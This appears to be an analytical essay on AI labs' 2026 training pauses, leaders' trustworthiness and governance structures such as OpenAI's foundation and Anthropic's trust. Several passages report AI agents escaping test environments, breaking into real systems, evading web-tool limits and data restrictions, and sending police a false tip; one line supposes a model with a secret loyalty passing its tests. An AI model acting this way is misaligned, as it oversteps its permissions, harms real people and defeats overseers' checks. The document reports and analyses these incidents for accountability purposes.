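The two training pauses totaled about 25 days, compared with the six months in Bostrom's example of a laboratory that needs time to build its controls. They were also for problems that engineers could identify and fix quickly, such as the gap in the filter. Nobody has yet seen a leading company stop for half a year because it didn't understand its own model. The closest case is the run that OpenAI put on hold in August pending more evidence of alignment, and the company did not say at the time how much evidence would be enough.

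OpenAI acted at least partly under outside pressure. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 escapes by its agents. Most of what the public knows about the pauses comes from OpenAI itself. Transluce, an outside AI evaluator, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote about it.

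### Whether rivals slowed down

There is little sign that OpenAI's rivals slowed down because OpenAI did. Two weeks after the August announcement, Axios contrasted a cautious OpenAI with an Anthropic courting customers, as both companies prepared to sell shares. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work that summer, froze the setup of some of its reinforcement learning, and paused training it considered non-essential. But Anthropic was responding to its own accidents, after a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs found three in which Claude models got out of their test environments.

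In September, Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The same month, Altman suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action (Umoh).

OpenAI seems to have lost little ground by pausing. Altman and Brockman said the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, yet in November its newest model was about level with Anthropic's. Either the pauses barely set OpenAI back, or it had been slightly ahead and lost that lead. Anthropic's partial freeze also makes the two companies harder to compare. If pauses of a few weeks barely set a company back, companies can pause more often than their executives suggest, even in a close race.

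On 30 November, Anthropic announced a different kind of pause. Amodei wrote that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This protects the public from a dangerous product and gives up revenue, but it needn't slow Anthropic's research. A company that keeps using its unreleased models internally might even extend its lead, because its researchers would have tools that nobody else could buy. To know whether Anthropic has slowed down, rivals would need to see how much computing power it is devoting to new models.

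### Anthropic's rule on pausing

For more than two years Anthropic had promised to stop if its safety work fell behind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with precautions the company had to have in place before it could go on. If the precautions weren't ready, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, if a reckless bad actor was heading towards catastrophe. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent ones. But neither exception covered the mere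 threat of falling behind competitors, so the promise was still some evidence that a leader would use its lead to be cautious.

Anthropic dropped that promise to pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred a more flexible approach over "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it binds a company when it would rather keep going.

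The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. It replaces the automatic stop with a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Time* magazine reported in February that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix with the same title.

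Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its promise, and that some decided safety commitments from AI companies were worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change on LessWrong, replies that its author had never expected such policies to produce a voluntary pause. The author hoped they would help people who disagreed about the risks to agree that pausing would be right under certain conditions, and that this agreement would lead to regulation. That may well have been the author's hope, but Anthropic did write that it would pause.

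There is a decent argument for the narrower promise, to pause only when ahead. Stopping alone achieves little while OpenAI and Google carry on, and a pause should help most when nobody else is close.

The condition is hard to meet in a close race. With the companies about a month apart and their best models hidden, Anthropic's leaders could honestly believe that they weren't clearly in front, and so could OpenAI's if they adopted the same rule. Neither would have to delay, however dangerous both thought the next model was. OpenAI's old promise to help a rival that was ahead has the same weakness when nobody is ahead. Anthropic's leaders also judge for themselves whether the company is leading, and when a delay would be expensive, they have an obvious reason to decide that it isn't.

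The companies' decisions in 2026 don't fit neatly with the idea that a lead lets a company be cautious. Google had the longest lead and may not have known how to use it. OpenAI stopped training twice when it had almost no lead, and Anthropic's release pause went further than anything its policy is known to require of a company in a close race. Accidents and the fear of more seem to have mattered more than the size of a company's lead, although four decisions by three companies can't establish a general rule. Anthropic has said since October that rules on releasing dangerous models may need a companion rule on the pace of research, and it plans to propose one by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)).

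## How a leader's trustworthiness is judged

Under Anthropic's current policy on pausing, the company's leaders decide for themselves whether it is ahead and how dangerous the next model is. Outsiders see little of what goes into such decisions at any leading company, so they ask instead whether they trust the people in charge. Trust depends on several qualities, and a leader can have some without the others. A chief executive might sincerely want AGI to benefit everyone but run a laboratory so badly that thieves steal the model. Another might care only about money and still keep every safety promise for fear of lawsuits.

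### Six qualities and the evidence for them

| Quality | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motives | The leader gives up money or power for the stated goal | Someone who wants to shape history may not care about money |
| Competence | Serious accidents are rare, and staff find them quickly | A company that never looks for accidents will report none |
| Honesty | Private records match public statements from the same time | Courts mostly open the records of people involved in lawsuits |
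| Promises kept under pressure | The leader keeps a promise after it becomes expensive | Many promises never become expensive, and some deserve to change |
| Treatment of dissent | Staff who object keep their jobs and can speak freely | Confidentiality can hide the reasons for a fair dismissal as well as an unfair one |
| Willingness to be checked | Someone outside the leader's control can say no | The leader may choose a weak or friendly overseer |

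Which of these six criteria matters most depends on which disaster someone fears. Someone who fears a loss of control will put competence and kept promises first, because a well-meaning leader who skips tests is still dangerous. Willingness to be checked matters most to those who fear a concentration of power. Founders talk a great deal about their motives, which are the hardest of the six to observe.

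### Grading the companies

The best-known attempt to judge developers systematically is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies rather than individuals. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and existential safety (plans for preventing an AI catastrophe). They used published documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded the companies from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

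Anthropic ranked first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ and 2.66 points out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Musk's xAI got an F with 0.65 points. None of the nine companies scored above a C− on existential safety, so a reader could fully trust the ranking and still conclude that none of them should be building AGI.

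The top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored close together. Assuming all seven reviewers count equally, Anthropic would have scored about 2.23 and finished behind OpenAI if three of them had graded it one letter lower throughout. Both companies lead xAI by far too much for a similar change to close the gap.

The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to write down or disclose. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition. Reviewers can credit a company for publishing a detailed safety policy, whether or not its engineers follow it. The reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems.

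The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral either. Its president, Max Tegmark, called Amodei's plan for a democratic coalition a "suicide race", and the institute says it publishes the index partly to create "reputational pressure" on companies. One reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". None of this makes the grades wrong, but someone who thinks the danger is small would probably give higher ones.

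### Altman's honesty

Sam Altman's honesty has probably been examined more closely in court than any other AI leader's. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo listed four insiders who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, according to The Mendocino Voice. They were Ilya Sutskever, former technology chief Mira Murati, and former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported that five witnesses described him as dishonest.

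Toner told the court that the board had no single reason for removing Altman in 2023, but described a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another.

Altman answered "I believe so" when Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, according to Bloomberg Government. He told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" with the board and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He said he didn't know what the four insiders had testified but disagreed with it. He also acknowledged having "told the occasional lie".

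Most people could make that last admission, so it matters much less than whom a chief executive misleads. Directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive, so one who deceives them can escape their supervision without changing any rules. Molo also brought up a 2023 Senate committee hearing where Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI but didn't mention an indirect interest. His statement could be literally true and still have given senators the wrong idea of what he stood to gain.

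Five accusations against Altman are stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds that Altman is dishonest, and thinks each accusation is twice as likely if he is dishonest as if he is honest. Five independent accusations would raise the odds of dishonesty to 32 to 1 (2⁵), or about 97%. If all five people were reporting the same quarrel, the odds would be 2 to 1, or about 67%. The right figure is presumably in between, because three of the accusers, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, sat on the same board and removed him together.

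Sutskever's memo deserves more weight than anything said in court because he wrote it for the board before Musk sued. He and Brockman had already told Altman in 2017 that they couldn't work out what he wanted. Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, but that didn't withdraw the memo's accusation. He testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

Private records are even better evidence, and the lawsuit made one of Greg Brockman's public. In November 2017 he wrote in his journal that OpenAI couldn't credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it was going to become a benefit corporation (a business with a stated public purpose) a few months later. The judge cited the entry when she allowed the case to go to trial. Nobody has published Hassabis's or Amodei's journals, so OpenAI's founders may look less honest than their rivals partly because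 the lawsuit exposed so much of what they wrote.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

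OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). The company told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose what any of them had done.

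Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

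On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking to the news site The Information any concerns about monitoring the Astra model, and wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end METR's work or restrict what outside auditors could see.

Both accounts may be partly right. Korbak could have told METR something that company policy forbade, and OpenAI could have punished him more harshly because METR's work was embarrassing. The company may have legal reasons for giving no details, and the three have reputations to protect. The fear about METR hasn't come true so far. In November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company. That counts against the worst interpretation of the dismissals, though it doesn't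 explain them.

Woo and Palazzolo reported in 2024 that OpenAI had similarly fired two researchers over alleged leaks (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on the safety team. Safety researchers handle evidence about dangerous models and often talk to outsiders, so even a secrecy policy that treated everyone alike would probably catch more of them. To tell whether OpenAI singled them out, we would need to know what happens to product engineers who break the same rules.

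An engineer still at OpenAI who has watched a guard walk a colleague out, with no public explanation, may have a reason to keep quiet about the next problem, even if the colleague deserved it.

### Musk and control

Elon Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Since OpenAI's early days, he had warned about one company or person controlling AI, but the terms he proposed in 2017 would have let him keep control of it for as long as he liked.

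Musk may sincerely fear concentrated power but make an exception for himself. In that case, he has the right motives but is still unwilling to be checked. His warnings aren't wrong just because he ignored them. Sutskever and Brockman relied on the same warning when they turned him down.

The trial testimony about Musk's management is harder to use. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported testimony that Musk lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development and had a hot temper. According to Tech Brew, Altman said Musk had insisted on ranking researchers by their achievements and then taking "a chainsaw through a bunch" of them. Musk was suing Altman, and OpenAI competes with xAI, so Altman had a reason to criticize him.

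xAI itself is better evidence, because Musk founded it and could make safety as high a priority there as he liked. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team. They also found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model. They may have missed work that xAI keeps private. But if they are broadly right, Musk got the independent laboratory he wanted and didn't make it a careful one.

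### Hassabis and the promise about weapons

Mallaby's biography gives a reassuring picture of Demis Hassabis. Hassabis meets Mallaby in a pub near the family home, has lived in the same house for more than ten years, and owns no yacht or holiday home. *The Infinity Man*, a favourable review in The Chip Letter, says the book leaves readers feeling that they can trust Hassabis and would rather he reached AGI first than Musk or Altman. The reviewer also suspects that Mallaby became a little too close to his subject.

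Hassabis's modest house is good evidence that he isn't doing this for money, but much weaker evidence about whether he wants power. Mallaby told Axios that the usual charge against Hassabis is that his wish to be the person who brings AI to the world is "messianic". Mallaby added that this is typical of successful founders. If he is right, that is a reason to worry about the other founders too. Hassabis has made a similar complaint about Altman, who he thinks "seems like he's doing it for power".

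There is also a small question about Hassabis's honesty. *DeepMind delusion* (2026), The Critic's hostile review of the same book, highlights co-founder Mustafa Suleyman's dismay at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees. Suleyman later went to run consumer AI at Microsoft, which makes him a rival as well as a former colleague. Unlike Altman, Hassabis has never had to answer such a charge under cross-examination.

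The promise about weapons is a more public test. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained an assurance that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, and Hassabis and another executive signed the blog post explaining the new principles. They pointed to growing global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead AI development.

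Google had made the promise, and Hassabis, as the head of a subsidiary, couldn't have enforced it alone. But he put his name to the change, and his reason, growing competition, is troubling. Governments want new weapons most when they are competing with one another, so a ban that lapses once competition grows was never worth much. Someone who thinks democracies need AI to defend themselves will reply that the original promise was a mistake and that withdrawing it openly was better than breaking it quietly.

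Either way, the episode does little to distinguish Hassabis from his rivals. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

Hassabis seems more willing than most founders to accept checks on his power, at least in principle. He told Mallaby that "humanity should run" AI and that the hard part was finding the right institutions. But the index's reviewers couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

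### What Anthropic disclosed

According to VandeHei, Dario Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and has compared himself to Leo Szilárd. The comparison suggests that his fear of catastrophe is real, but good motives don't prevent mistakes. Szilárd was sincere too, and he overestimated how close Germany was to a bomb.

Anthropic has a mixed record of keeping its promises. The index's reviewers want it to restore the commitment to pause that it dropped in February 2026. But in mid-2026 Anthropic still limited the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, despite a bitter dispute with the US government over military use. The same reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude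 had played. Anthropic can hardly assure anyone that a customer is respecting its limits if it doesn't know what its model did.

Anthropic's accident reports from the summer and autumn of 2026 are the most detailed evidence about its conduct. An earlier search had found three break-ins during cybersecurity tests but missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

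In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed "a failure of operational security" and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

More disclosures followed on 9 October in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House.

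Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, writing, "I may have information regarding this case" (IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)).

Two weeks later the company published its analysis of a more serious incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had disclosed in August. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5, running with internet access and without the usual safeguards, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

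These reports are evidence for Anthropic's honesty and against its competence. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more accidents than one that searches none, so developers should not be ranked by how many they admit. But Anthropic decided for itself how serious most of the cases were, and it used Claude to look for Claude's misconduct. Outsiders also had a part in the two most awkward discoveries, which Anthropic might not have brought to light on its own. Staff found the fourth break-in only because they were preparing files for METR, and the British institute published its findings first.

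Some of Anthropic's staff doubt that the company is careful enough. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. That is a modest sign that people there can disagree openly, though evidence that neither of them suffered for it later would be more convincing.

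Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*), which makes it hard to dismiss him as self-interested. Resignations are less useful for comparing companies, because all of them have had some. In one week of February 2026, senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, several of them over ethical concerns (Tech Brew, 2026, *One exit after another*).

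### Using weak evidence

Most people who know these leaders well enough to judge them have worked for them, competed with them or sued them. Amodei used to work for Altman and now runs OpenAI's closest rival, and in VandeHei's account he deeply distrusts Altman. Ignoring all of these witnesses would leave only strangers, who know very little. It makes more sense to ask what a witness gained or lost by speaking, and whether the complaint came before the quarrel. Coxon's resignation and Sutskever's memo hold up fairly well by those standards, but Hassabis's remark about Altman does not.

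Nobody has yet seen how these leaders would behave with the power that AGI might give them. A chief executive who needs investors, engineers and the goodwill of regulators has reasons to behave well that could disappear once AI does most of the work. A leader planning to seize power would have good reason to act trustworthy until then, much as an AI model with a secret loyalty could pass all its tests.

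Bad conduct is better evidence of a leader's character than good conduct. Someone who misleads a board that can fire him is unlikely to become more candid with a board that can't. But if he has always been honest with a board that can fire him, he may be honest by nature or only because he could be fired. A founder's confidence in himself is almost no evidence, because nearly every founder in this history has concluded that he was the right person for the job.

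Even so, people can't avoid choosing between leaders. Engineers decide where to work, investors decide whom to fund, and governments decide whose models to buy. If they refuse to compare leaders, they will mostly end up helping whoever is already ahead.

Suppose one candidate's victory would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and another's would carry 30%. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average risk of 20%. If people using the evidence pick the safer candidate 65% of the time, the risk falls to 17% (0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 30%). Judgement only slightly better than a coin toss therefore lowers the risk by three percentage points, which is a lot when the outcome is a catastrophe.

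But people tend to stop checking someone they trust. If a government trusted the winner enough to drop outside audits, and this added more than three points to the risk, choosing by coin toss and keeping the audits would have been safer. It is therefore safer to use rough evidence about character to decide who needs extra scrutiny than to excuse anyone from scrutiny.

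## Can institutions hold a leader to its promises?

A leader's character is hard to judge, so it would help if someone else could overrule a leader who breaks a promise. DeepMind's founders spent about four years trying to give a board that power over their laboratory.

### Project Mario

The oversight committee that met at SpaceX in 2015 hadn't worked, and Demis Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wanted something stronger from Google. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, describes their talks with Google in *Project Mario*, a March 2026 article in the magazine Colossus.

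The plan was for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company) and three independents. A majority was five votes, so either side would have needed two of the independents to win a disputed vote. If Alphabet had wanted to sell DeepMind's technology to an army and the founders had objected, two independents siding with them could have stopped the sale. The outcome of such disputes would have depended largely on who chose the independents and who could replace them.

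DeepMind would also have become a company without shareholders, a form that British law allows and many charities use. Nobody can buy control of such a company or demand a dividend from it, but it can't raise money by selling shares either. Reid Hoffman, who had been at the SpaceX meeting, pledged $1 billion. In 2018 the talks produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal. It included $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years. By 2019 the talks had collapsed, and Alphabet still owned DeepMind outright.

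The founders had little to bargain with. They could threaten to resign, but Alphabet would have kept the research and the computers. Hoffman's pledge would have funded only eight months of work at the rate in the term sheet.

Alphabet also had an ordinary business reason to refuse. Unilever had let its ice-cream subsidiary Ben & Jerry's keep an independent board, and in the resulting dispute seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings (Fortune, 2026). One critic told the magazine that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". Someone worried about AGI would want a board whose members are hard to remove, but that also gives a parent company a reason never to create one.

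Even if Alphabet had signed, the money would probably have run out. The term sheet's $1.5 billion a year was six times Andrej Karpathy's estimate of DeepMind's 2016 spending, excluding computers. But by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic alone had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, 53 times the term sheet's ten-year total. With no shares to sell, DeepMind would have had to ask Alphabet for more, and Alphabet could have asked for control in return.

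### Hassabis's case for influence from inside

Hassabis concluded from all this that "Safety isn't about governance structures" and decided that he could do more good through his influence inside the company. The Council on Foreign Relations, where his biographer Mallaby works, says Mallaby also interviewed Hassabis's rivals, business partners and estranged co-founder. The history of the talks therefore doesn't rest on Hassabis's word alone, though the conclusion he drew from them is his own judgment.

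Relying on the leader personally has some advantages. A board meets a few times a year and gets most of its information from executives, while the head of a laboratory can see a bad test result the day it arrives and move people and computers to deal with it. A leader whom the company badly needs may also get concessions that no contract would have secured.

But outsiders then have to rely on one person's character, and on that person keeping the job. Hassabis gave it up in August 2026. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is only a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Some employees saw this as a further loss of influence for a once-independent unit, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

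Hassabis wrote in a memo that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). In his new role, he advises Kavukcuoglu and works with Pichai on AGI strategy (9to5Google, 2026). He may still have a good deal of influence, but it now depends on whether Kavukcuoglu and Pichai take his advice. Kavukcuoglu's memo promised to keep DeepMind's mission and to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

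According to one engineer in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting from London to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Nolan also reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next big model, had missed three release deadlines. Google didn't link the change at the top to the delays. If there was a link, it's bad news for anyone relying on a leader's influence, because a leader who used that influence to hold a model back for safety would also miss deadlines, and would lose influence as a result.

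#### The Pentagon deal

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* calls this a cautionary tale, because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like it would happen.

Staff used most of the means they had to oppose the deal. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months arguing against the deal inside the company, tried to enlist Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and resigned in June. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". A group in London began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service. The deal still stood when Nolan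 wrote about the dispute in August.

Outsiders can't tell whether Hassabis's influence failed here. He had publicly supported dropping Google's promise on weapons the year before, so he may have agreed with the deal and not needed to use his influence. He may also have argued against it in private and lost. A board like the one in Project Mario would at least have had to vote.

### What happened to two earlier boards

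In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people to discuss the ethics of its AI work. The council couldn't remove anyone or stop anything. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member resigned. Google shut the council down nine days after announcing it. This shows how easily a company can abolish a body that exists only at its discretion, but it is very little evidence about whether a stronger council would work.

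OpenAI's board had much stronger formal powers. Until 2025 a nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. They could dismiss the chief executive, and neither investors nor staff could dismiss them. Microsoft had no vote, although it had committed about $13 billion.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors used this power. They dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Greg Brockman as chair, who then resigned. Microsoft offered to hire both men and anyone who wanted to join them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

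So people who had no vote on the board removed its directors. The directors controlled a legal entity, but its value lay mostly in staff who could leave and in computers that Microsoft supplied. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made their shares nearly worthless.

The board made this worse by explaining so little. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation with no details. Some might have chosen differently if they had seen the evidence in Sutskever's memo, though the directors presumably had legal reasons to be careful.

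The staff may also have been right. A law firm OpenAI hired to review the episode concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. If the directors made a mistake, the revolt corrected it. Either way, a board that needs the staff's agreement to dismiss a chief executive is a weak safeguard against a popular one.

### OpenAI's foundation

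In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. In May 2025 it decided to keep the nonprofit in control, partly, by its own account, because of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In this case, officials outside the company apparently got it to give up something it wanted.

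When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation. The foundation started with about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them at any time. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive. Delaware's attorney general also secured a term that lets a safety committee of the foundation halt a model's release.

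Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, which weakens the foundation's check on the business. If the business's directors approve a risky release, the foundation can overrule them only if most of those same people change their minds. The safety committee's chair sat only on the foundation's board, which gives the committee some independence from the business. Nobody has yet seen the committee halt a release that Altman wanted, and OpenAI presented the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own decision.

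The foundation's legal power to remove Altman is clearer now than the board's was in 2023, but if the foundation tried to use it, staff could still leave, as they threatened to do then.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. They choose their own successors. The share offering in November 2026 kept the trust but also gave the founders a large block of votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of shares.

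| Share | Who holds it | What it decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| Class F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| Class A | Public investors and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
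| Class N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

The board has seven seats, so the trust fills four and the founders can normally fill three. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that selling more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' majority, and that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees can't order a training run to stop, but they can replace directors who refuse to stop it.

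The trust's four-to-three majority is thin, and the founders have a way to contest it. When the trust nominates someone for the "designated" seat, one of its four, or removes that seat's holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for companies controlled by another party, in this case the trust.

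Suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei should be removed and try to replace all four of their directors with people who will vote to remove him. The committee refuses to let them replace the designated director, and the staff side with the founders. The trust then has three votes against four, from the founders' three directors and the designated one. This is presumably what Mowshowitz means in writing that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a good corporate governance body than an AI safety body.

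The staff vote turns what happened informally at OpenAI into a rule. That may be wise, since a board that ignores the staff could lose them. But Anthropic's employees mostly work for the founders and own shares, so they are not an obvious choice to judge a dispute over whether the founders are moving too fast.

#### How the trust has worked so far

The trust has been slow to use even its uncontested powers. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. That left six directors, only three of them chosen by the trust. Under the rules before the share offering, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, according to the reading of the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). So for about five months, the three directors the trust had chosen couldn't outvote the other three if Amodei disagreed with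 them.

One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar had been lenient as a trustee. But the trust works only if its members want nothing from the company, and a trustee who hopes for a senior job there wants something from it. An easy fix would be to ban trustees from taking such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust.

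Outsiders have also had trouble learning what the trust may do. Four days before the company published its filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic hadn't disclosed. As loops explains, the company must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to act through their directors. The same post called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, which would contain any procedure for dissolving the trust. The trust's designers said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it, and that the required majority would rise over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)).

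The trust already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or may not have had the votes to stop it. Either way, they didn't hold the company to the promise. There is no public case of them removing a director.

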